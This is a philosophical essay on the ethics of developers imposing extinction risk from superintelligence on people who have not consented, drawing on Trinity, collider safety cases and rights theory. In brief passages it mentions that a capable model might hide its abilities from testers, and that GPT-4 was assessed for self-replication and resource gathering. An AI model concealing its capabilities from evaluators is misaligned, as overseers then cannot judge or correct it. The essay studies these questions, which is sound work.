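# The ethics of imposing catastrophic risk on people who have not consented

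## The question and an example to judge

A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, such as driving or running a chemical plant. The largest impositions carry a catastrophic risk, which here means a chance that most or all of humanity dies or permanently loses control of its future. Nuclear weapons, particle colliders, research on dangerous pathogens and schemes to engineer the climate have raised the question of who may take such chances, and on what terms. Today the main case is advanced AI. A small number of developers (the companies and state bodies that build the most advanced systems) are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Some of their leaders have said publicly that it could kill everyone, though they also expect enormous benefits from it. Almost none of the people who would bear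 the risk have agreed to it, and the question is whether a company or a state may go ahead anyway.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi carrying three members of a family towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks them whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. They say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5, and lists three differences. In the AI case, nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly larger, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences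 strengthen the developer's duty to hold back.

The failure to ask surely does. Whether the size of the stakes does too is less clear, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible harm, and the taxi case is persuasive largely because the jump would gain so little. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by about 146 days, and the jump saves five minutes. We can see that this is a bad trade without a theory of consent. But suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The jump might then be a reasonable gamble, and it starts to matter a great deal whom the driver asks and what he may do if the passengers disagree. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats AI as closer to the second case and compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

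### How extinction differs from ordinary risks

Societies put up with many imposed risks, and they have some standard ways of making them tolerable. One is to let people leave. Someone who fears a nearby refinery can move, at some expense, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction.

The philosopher Endörfer (2025) argues that banning highly beneficial but risky activities outright is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate the people they harm is likely to be a very important part of any compromise. But compensation would be impossible after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls such harms "practically non-compensable", since nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment. He says the same of lesser disasters that would stop the courts from functioning, or that would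 be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, such as a million deaths. In a commentary for the legal institute LawAI, Weil writes that courts could adjust liability law to deter these risks in advance. That would give developers a reason to take care, but it wouldn't compensate anyone who died.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, turns this thought into the principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could repair. If the principle allows no exceptions, it seems to forbid too much, since a death on the road is also irreparable and few people conclude that all driving must stop. Extinction differs from a road death because it would also remove everyone who could respond to the harm. After a fatal crash, courts can still make the driver pay the victim's children, and engineers can redesign the junction.

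Many of the people at risk also could not consent even if a developer asked them. Neither small children nor people who do not exist yet can weigh such a gamble. The world had 132 million births in 2025 (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*). At that rate, a risk lasting a decade would threaten more than a billion people born after it began. Later generations would live only if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about whether those lives count at all. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that would exist only if a certain choice is made. On both views, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would have come after them.

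The people imposing the risk are also exposed to it. The taxi driver is in the car, and the developer's staff live on the same planet as everyone else. Their exposure is some evidence that they are sincere, and perhaps that they are being careful, but it is no evidence that the other people at risk have given permission. If a man stakes his own house and his neighbour's on the same hand of cards, he has consented only to the loss of his own.

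### Four questions that often run together

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". That is accurate, but Bostrom set out to calculate whether the gamble is worth taking for people now alive, and he says openly that he leaves other perspectives aside. Häggström's deeper worry is that policymakers will take the result as a recommendation. They might well, because the issue involves at least four separate questions, and an answer to any one of them is easy to mistake for an overall verdict.

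The first question is whether the risk is prudent, meaning whether taking the gamble is better than what would happen if nobody took it. The usual tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts have often measured danger this way since an influential 1975 study of reactor safety, commonly using the number of deaths as the measure of harm.

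Second, does the act violate anyone's rights? The same entry compares throwing a brick down on a person from a high building with throwing one down without first checking whether anybody is below. Both acts are wrong, but in different ways, and a probability does not obviously capture the difference. It also does not capture the difference between a risk someone takes and a risk someone else puts on her. If a climber accepts a 1% chance of death and a driver forces the same chance on a passenger, only the passenger has a complaint. A prudent act can also violate someone's rights. A surgeon who performs a sensible operation on a competent patient who has refused it wrongs her, even if the operation cures her.

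Third, can the person who acts justify the risk to everyone it affects? Contractualism holds that an act is permissible only if the person who acts can justify it to each person affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes this as treating people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. A good total outcome is not enough, because one person may lose badly so that many others gain a little. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by how people fare in each possible outcome. A vaccine that saves thousands of children and kills one in a million is good ex ante for every child who gets it, but ex post some child has died and the others have benefited. Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harms that occur and the risks people live under.

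In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: people who could have lived would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain and death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only those are harms to particular people.

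Fourth, did the decider have the authority to decide? A stranger who vaccinates someone else's child may have acted prudently, and in a way he could justify to the child, but the decision was still not his to make. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar charge in February 2026, when he said that governments which let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are guilty of a dereliction of duty, as Fortune (2026) reported. He was accusing governments of leaving the choice to private firms, so although the roulette image is about bad odds, better odds would not fully answer the accusation.

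### Launch now or wait ten years

In an invented case, a developer can either launch a superintelligence now, with a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die, or wait ten years while safety research continues, after which the chance is 2%. A successful launch at either time would end death from disease, ageing and accidents. Until then, these causes kill about 170,000 people a day, the figure Bostrom uses.

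The expected death toll from launching now is therefore 10% of 8 billion, or 800 million. Over ten years of waiting, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million. That leaves 7.38 billion people to face the 2% risk, which adds about 148 million expected deaths.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths before the launch | none | 620 million |
| People alive at the launch | 8 billion | 7.38 billion |
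| Chance that the launch kills everyone | 10% | 2% |
| Expected deaths from the launch | 800 million | 148 million |
| Total expected deaths | 800 million | 768 million |

Waiting is better by 32 million, a margin of 4%. That margin is too small to rely on, because launching now would be better if ten years of research reduced the risk only to 2.5%.

The case ignores births. A decade of them at the current rate would expose more people to the 2% risk and raise the total for waiting to about 795 million, which nearly closes the gap between the two totals. The rounding of the population and death figures matters less. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives 8.30 billion people for 2026 and a death rate equivalent to about 175,000 deaths a day, which would make the totals roughly 830 million and 792 million. The case also assumes that success ends ordinary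 death at once. If the cures took a few years to arrive, deaths would rise roughly equally in both totals. Finally, the case treats the launch as a single moment, as Bostrom's own model does, though he notes that the real process may be gradual, with many advances and deployments.

The example's biggest simplification is that the developer knows the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probabilities, strictly speaking, involve things like fair dice and coins. The chance that a man over 60 has diabetes is a frequency, which a doctor can find by counting cases among such men, but there are no past launches of superintelligence to count. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, call this the problem of the single case, which frequency theories of probability have not solved. So the 10% in the example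 has to be a degree of belief, and two well-informed people could hold very different ones. This seriously limits any real calculation of this kind when a difference of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking.

Still, the case is useful because it was designed to give two very different gambles nearly equal expected deaths. If the developer launches now, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that humanity ends. If it waits, about 620 million people die for certain, most of them old or already ill, and the chance of extinction falls to 2%. A plain count of expected deaths gives extinction no extra weight beyond the number of people it would kill. Averaged over the whole population, each person's chance of dying is 10% if the developer launches now and 9.6% if it waits. But hardly anyone's risk from waiting is close to that average. A man of 90 will probably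 not live through the wait, while a healthy child's risk is little more than the 2% chance of extinction.

According to Placani and Broadhead, many ethicists agree that whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its probability and severity. Other considerations include voluntariness, rights, the distribution of risks and benefits, and the availability of alternatives. In most policy disputes, these must be weighed against a large difference in the number of lives at stake. In this example there is almost no difference, so the judgment has to rest on the other considerations.

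Someone judging the developer would first ask how large the risk is, what the alternative is and how often developers repeat the gamble, and then ask about rights and consent. Next, they would consider what each living person stands to gain or lose, how cautious to be on other people's behalf, and whether the burdens fall fairly. Finally, they would consider the claims of future people, the defence that a rival would launch anyway, and who has the authority to approve the risk.

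## State the risk, the alternative and how often it is taken

In the example, launching now imposes a 10% risk of extinction only if the alternative is that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If the developer would otherwise launch in ten years at 2%, launching now adds 8 percentage points. If an equally careful rival would otherwise launch tomorrow, it adds nothing. If a more careless rival would otherwise launch at 15%, the developer can describe its own launch as a 5-point reduction in risk. The developer's machine is equally dangerous in all four cases, so anyone who quotes a figure for the risk imposed has assumed an alternative, perhaps without noticing.

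The benefit of launching also depends on the alternative. If nobody ever builds the technology, all 8 billion people now alive will eventually die of something else, so a plain count of deaths favours launching even at a 90% risk of extinction. That absurd result is a good reason to count years of life instead, as Bostrom does. If a rival would launch six months later, launching now saves only the people who would have died in those six months, about 31 million.

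The realistic alternative depends on who is choosing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. So a single company cannot choose a world without superintelligence, though a large enough coalition of governments might be able to. The company and the coalition could both calculate correctly and still disagree about how much risk the same launch adds, because they would be comparing it with different alternatives.

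A developer also has an interest in describing the alternative as grim, because it looks careful beside reckless rivals. Whether a rival's conduct excuses the developer's is a separate question, but even comparing the risks requires evidence of when the rival would launch and how dangerous its launch would be. The developer also has to show that the rival would launch only if the developer did not. If both launch, and each launch independently carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%.

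Humanity would also face extinction risk without AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before counting AI, because of threats such as nuclear war and climate change. He gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Background risk of this kind can easily determine which choice is better in the example. Suppose that each decade carries a 1% chance of some other catastrophe that kills everyone, and that a successful superintelligence would prevent it. The expected deaths from waiting then rise from 768 million to about 840 million, which is more than the expected deaths from launching now.

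An existing danger counts in favour of a new one only to the extent that the new one would reduce it. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that several people involved in policy at particle colliders discussed an "asteroid test", which an experiment passes if its risk of ending humanity is below that of a large asteroid strike, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry which killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die naturally. He is right, because running a collider does not reduce the risk from asteroids.

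### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept in exchange for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Readers often confuse this figure, the better known of his numbers, with the risk he expects.

Häggström warns against using such a number to decide whether to release a particular model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release independently carried that risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

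This isn't really an objection to Aaronson, who named the risk he would accept once, for a single enormous reward. On that reading, the 2% covers the whole enterprise, and if 35 equally risky releases shared it, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. But nobody tracks the total. Each developer decides about its own next model, and a risk that looks modest to one company is one of many that the public faces.

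The multiplication assumes that each release carries an independent risk, which is doubtful. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a training method shared by all the models has a fatal flaw, and that any such flaw would appear in the first release. If that release were safe, the next 34 would add no risk. But successive models are more capable, and a method that controls a weak system may fail with a strong one. Probably most releases carry almost no risk of extinction and a few carry nearly all of it. This makes the total risk hard to calculate, but people are still exposed to it.

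The same point applies to waiting. If the developer in the example releases a stronger model each year of its ten-year wait, and each release has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the interim releases alone carry a 9.6% risk. Adding the final launch at 2% brings the total to 11.4%, which is worse than launching now.

### When the safety argument is wrong

All these sums take the estimates as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability of disaster is really calculating it on the assumption that her own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the full probability is:

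P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in 100,000, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths rise from 8 to 80,000.

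A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed is not an especially harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which suggested that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The error can lie in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. The American physicists who tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954 were capable and knew that a mistake could be deadly, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7. The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their illustration, which, multiplied by the chance of a flaw, gives a total risk of about one in a million.

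An unknown error could make the true risk larger or smaller than the estimate. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error raises it. But an estimate of 10% falls to 7.3% if there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken and the risk in that case is 1%. The formula therefore counts most against claims that something is almost perfectly safe.

Applying the formula to the example can reverse the ranking and then reverse it again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safety case after the ten years is flawed, in which case the risk is still 10%. The 2% risk from launching then becomes 2.8%, and launching now looks better. But if there is also a 10% chance that today's estimate is flawed and the true risk of launching now is 30%, the 10% risk from launching now becomes 12%, and waiting looks better again.

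### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off an unstoppable chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined the possibility in report LA-602. As Kent summarises it, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a reaction to spread through the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and that one consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely. They thought reactions in steam from the oceans were less of a danger still. But they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

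The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström dates the report on atmospheric ignition to 1946, so the decision must have rested on earlier versions of the reasoning. The physicists were right, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström objects that those in charge did not know this at the time. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In it, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and called for further research into these risks, but it released the model anyway.

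LA-602 contains no probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe proved to be higher than that, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Yet Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. The figure is worthless as evidence about the physics, but it is more interesting as evidence of what a responsible official considered tolerable, because a three-in-a-million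 chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion.

Compton tolerated the risk because of the war. The Allies had started the project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the July 1945 test, so the alternative that had originally justified the risk no longer existed.

### The colliders

In 1999 a few people began to worry publicly about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up in New York. The most discussed danger was a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists wrote reassuring assessments. Both had good theoretical reasons for thinking such strangelets impossible, and both also pointed out that cosmic rays cause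 similar collisions all the time. If these collisions produced killer strangelets, the Moon would not have lasted 4.5 billion years and astronomers would see far more exploding stars.

A group led by Arnon Dar used the stars to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. Wit Busza's group used the Moon and, on its most cautious assumptions, could lower the limit only to about 1 in 100,000. Kent multiplied these limits by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 and 60,000 expected deaths. He then asked whether anyone would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

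Kent's multiplication is sound, but it shows less than it may seem to, because the figures are upper limits on the risk. The evidence from nature cannot exclude anything smaller, and as Kent stresses, the true risk may well be zero. He objects to treating those limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves. British rules on nuclear waste allowed a risk of roughly one in a million a year of killing about five people. The same standard, scaled up to the world's population, would require a limit near one in a million billion a year.

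The physicists also made elementary mistakes about risk. The first version of the Busza paper said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", though a risk that high would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but in 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old version. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years, forgetting that repeated risks accumulate. If the risk were as high as the group's own bound allowed, a run of that length would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

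Worse, the argument from nature had a gap. If such disasters were common in the universe, the only observers would be on planets that had been lucky enough to escape them, so our own planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark identified this gap in 2005 and calculated a corrected upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion a year, which is very reassuring. But as Ord and colleagues note, RHIC had by then been running for five years on a flawed safety case.

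CERN's Large Hadron Collider got a better assessment. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against a disaster caused by black holes. Any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they could hardly shed their electric charge in the way a disaster would require. If they did that too, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail, which is how a safety case can reduce the second term of the formula. But Mangano went too far when he cited a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues concluded that the assessment should not be the final word. If society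 would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

In all these cases, people who wanted the project to go ahead also judged its safety. The physicists building the bomb checked it themselves, the RHIC laboratory chose whom to consult, and Mangano worked at CERN. They seem to have been right about the physics every time. But none of them had agreed with the public beforehand how much risk would be too much, and a safety review is a weak check when the reviewers set the limit after seeing the result.

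### Whose estimate counts

Unlike the collider physicists, many AI developers say that what they are building is dangerous. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, 2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Scher and colleagues collect similar figures from outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, has said 20%, and in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

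These figures estimate different events. Amodei's catastrophe need not kill everyone. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's estimate of "maybe 20%" within a year, which includes being alive but unable to live normally because of a war. The figures also change. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the risk at 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

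Some critics think the whole discussion is misconceived. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that it is a flattering story that makes the industry's products sound like the work of dangerous geniuses. He objects to the framing more than to the numbers. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard whose probability people claim to know. Hall interviewed security specialists who saw recent cases of AI agents breaking into real systems as mainly a faster version of a familiar problem.

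Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on how civilisations end. But having a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and the sceptics would have to be extremely confident for the risk to be negligible. Someone who is 90% confident that there is no risk, and gives the remaining 10% to Hubinger's lower figure, should estimate a 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does not claim to know who is right, and joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly for that reason. He calculates that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

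The estimated risk also depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else would. The ordinary average is 25%, which is the correct answer if each camp is equally likely to be right.

Much of this disagreement matters little, though, for judging a developer's own conduct. A driver who believes his brakes are failing is reckless to drive on, even if a mechanic would have told him they were fine. Similarly, a developer that sincerely puts the risk at 10% cannot excuse itself by citing Ball's scepticism unless it comes to share that scepticism. The disagreement matters more for governments, which have to decide which outsiders and insiders to believe.

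They also have to decide what happens while the argument goes on. Häggström puts the onus on developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. Aaronson argues that demands for proof of safety have done great harm before, as when campaigners against nuclear power made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead. Delay isn't neutral in the example either, since about 620 million people die during the ten years. If any claim of doom were enough to shift the burden of proof, a crank could halt anything by naming a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that last worry by pointing out that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny.

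A fair approach would split the burden of proof between both sides. Those who warn of a disaster should describe a plausible way it could happen, which nobody can do for dropping a pencil, and Benthall's demand for precision is reasonable at that stage. Once they have done this and a substantial share of the field takes the warning seriously, the developer should have to answer it, because the developer wants to impose the risk and holds most of the evidence. Aaronson's nuclear example is a reason to count everything that would be lost through delay, but it doesn't excuse the developer from making its case.

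Kent wants people with no stake in the experiment to help judge such a case against a limit agreed well in advance. Ord and colleagues would add a "red team" to attack the case. The leading AI developers now mostly test their own models against thresholds they wrote themselves. Häggström thinks that even honest testing cannot establish that a model is safe, because no finite set of tests covers everything the model will meet in use, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

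## Ask whether exposure to the risk violates rights

Suppose the developer in the example launches now, nobody dies, and the cures arrive. Years later, people learn that the company took a one-in-ten chance with their lives. It isn't obvious that they have a complaint, since they lost nothing and gained a great deal.

Many philosophers think that a risk can wrong someone even if no harm comes of it. Judith Jarvis Thomson called such cases pure risks, and the usual example is Russian roulette. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) discusses a version in which A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Yet a bystander could have used force to stop A, the state could punish A afterwards, and no amount of fun for A would have justified the act. Smith treats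 these as signs that A infringed B's rights. The developer's 10% risk corresponds to a revolver with ten chambers, and the 2% risk from launching after ten years corresponds to one with fifty.

A developer has a far better reason for imposing a risk than A has for pulling the trigger. But we need to know what A did to B before we can judge whether the developer's reason is good enough.

### What a harmless risk does to someone

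One answer is that the risk is itself a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms", and *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) adapts one of her examples. An airline lets a full plane take off with faults that might stop an engine. This raises every passenger's chance of dying, so it seems natural to say that the passengers are already worse off. If people have a right not to be harmed by others, the airline has infringed it before any engine fails.

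Stephen Perry denies that risks are harms. Suppose a toxin in a factory makes 25% of the men who breathe it ill. In a deterministic world, the toxin sickens only men with certain bodily traits, and the others were never going to fall ill. The 25% is the share of the group who fall ill, and we use it because we cannot tell which men have those traits. Perry later accepted that some toxins are different, because they weaken everyone who breathes them and leave each person more prone to disease.

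Perry's argument seems to fit superintelligence rather well. By launch, the machine's design may already settle whether it will kill everyone, and the 10% may reflect only the developer's uncertainty. On this view, if the machine turns out to be safe, nobody was ever in danger.

A safe launch would not show that the developer had acted rightly. Steigleder imagines a man who finds a pistol on a table, has no idea whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty. The companion was never in danger, so it is hard to identify even a risk-harm, but the man should not have done it. Steigleder concludes that such acts should be judged by the danger a reasonable person would have had to assume at the time. For the same reason, the atmosphere's failure to ignite does not show that the Trinity test was a justified gamble.

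John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks the wrong in imposing them is the loss of freedom. He argues that a person needs a range of acceptable options to lead an autonomous life. A risk makes some of those options unsafe, just as a hidden trap removes the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody knows about it. Oberdiek concludes that people have a right against the risk, because their interest in keeping their options is strong enough to put others under a duty.

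Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for Jotwell in 2018, found a case that this account handles badly. A surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does. None of the patient's options has become more dangerous than any other, yet the surgeon has clearly done him a serious wrong. Extinction risk is similar, because the launch would be equally likely to kill people who stay at home and people who go out. Oberdiek's account is therefore weakest for the risks with the highest stakes. One could reply that death removes every option, but then the complaint is just that the launch might kill people, and describing this as a loss of options adds little.

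When Google was testing self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, in 2018, some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. A family whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit made another kind of complaint: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think that complaints like this are about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere with you at will, whether or not that person uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who is unfree because the master could change his mind. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that someone who can endanger others as he pleases, without having to answer for it, has the same kind of power over what they can safely do, and therefore wrongs them even if the danger is small and nothing happens.

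This describes the position of AI developers better than Oberdiek's traps do. In the example, if the developer already has a machine it could launch, and nobody can stop it from doing so, everyone's safety depends on the developer's goodwill throughout the ten years of waiting. Waiting reduces the risk of death, but only an outside check on the developer would end the domination.

However, the account applies too broadly, since people who play frisbee in a park or drive to work also endanger others at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits usually outweigh the domination in such cases, which leaves open how large the benefits have to be. The account also fails to explain some wrongs. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man's dog is wrong, but not because the dog has lost its standing as a free citizen, and much the same is true of babies. Maheshwari and Nyholm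 accept that those cases need another explanation, which matters here because a launch endangers every baby alive.

Steigleder's explanation is simpler and applies to more cases. If other people have a duty not to kill someone, they cannot be free to create a danger of killing him whenever they like. The right not to be killed therefore implies a right not to be exposed to that danger without sufficient reason. This covers the cases of the sponge, the pistol and the babies, but whether a risk violates rights now depends on what counts as a sufficient reason.

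### The problem of paralysis

Nearly everything people do puts someone else at risk. Making toast, in Smith's example, has perhaps one chance in billions of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. If any probability is enough, nobody may make toast or drive to work. This objection, called the problem of paralysis, is why Thomson only tentatively proposed a right against all risk.

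The obvious fix is to give people a right only against risks above a certain size, but Nozick doubted that anyone could justify such a threshold. In the tradition of rights he was discussing, even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size for harms that are sure to happen, there is no obvious reason to set one for harms that might not. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* makes a similar point about driving. It is unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian and acceptable with a 1 in a billion chance, but nobody has derived a credible threshold between the two.

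The exact threshold hardly matters in the running example. Smith uses 1 in 500,000 for the sake of argument. The 10% risk from launching now is 50,000 times larger than that, and the 2% risk from launching in ten years is 10,000 times larger. Any threshold low enough to protect pedestrians would therefore forbid the developer to launch at either time. A right of this kind favours never launching, unless research can reduce the risk to almost nothing or the people at risk waive the right by consenting, whereas the table of expected deaths favours waiting ten years.

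Thresholds also give strange results for small risks. Suppose only one of 100,000 revolvers is loaded, with a bullet in one of its six chambers. A picks a revolver at random and fires it at B. The risk of shooting B is 1 in 600,000, which is below Smith's threshold, but A still seems to violate B's rights.

David McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond, he exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. If he tips it into a river, he exposes a million people downstream to a 1 in a million risk each, and the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 63%. If exposure violated rights only above a threshold set somewhere between those two individual risks, he could not use the pond but could use the river, although the river is far more likely to result in harm to somebody.

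McCarthy concludes that every risk, however small, infringes a right, so the river involves a million infringements and the pond only one. He avoids the conclusion that almost every action is wrong by denying that rights are absolute. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine if that is the only way to save her life and there is no time to ask. In Thomson's terms, she infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because she has sufficient justification. Similarly, someone who makes toast infringes the neighbour's rights but is permitted to do so.

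The usual objection is that a right offers very little protection if a wish for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible and firing one of the 100,000 revolvers at B is not. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that A intends to put B at risk, whereas someone making toast merely foresees the risk. Smith answers with a case in which A's toaster is broken and a third party offers him toast if he fires one of the revolvers at B. A wants only his breakfast, not to endanger anyone, but he is hardly any better. Developers also do not want to put anyone at risk, but their good intentions do little to justify the launch, so the justification has to come from the benefits.

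### Compensation and fair exchange

People who override a right often owe something afterwards. The woman who took the medicine should replace it if she can. Compensation therefore looks like a way to allow useful risks while still taking rights seriously, and Endörfer makes it central to his compromise over risky but beneficial activities. It works best when the victims survive and can be identified. Compensation owed only when harm occurs does nothing for people the risk kills. Paying people for the exposure itself would bring back the problem of paralysis, because a driver would owe money to every pedestrian she passes.

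Since nobody can compensate the victims of extinction afterwards, a developer would have to pay people in advance. Even $1,000 per person, which is surely less than most people would want for a one-in-ten chance of death, would cost $8 trillion, and anyone who refused the money would still be at risk.

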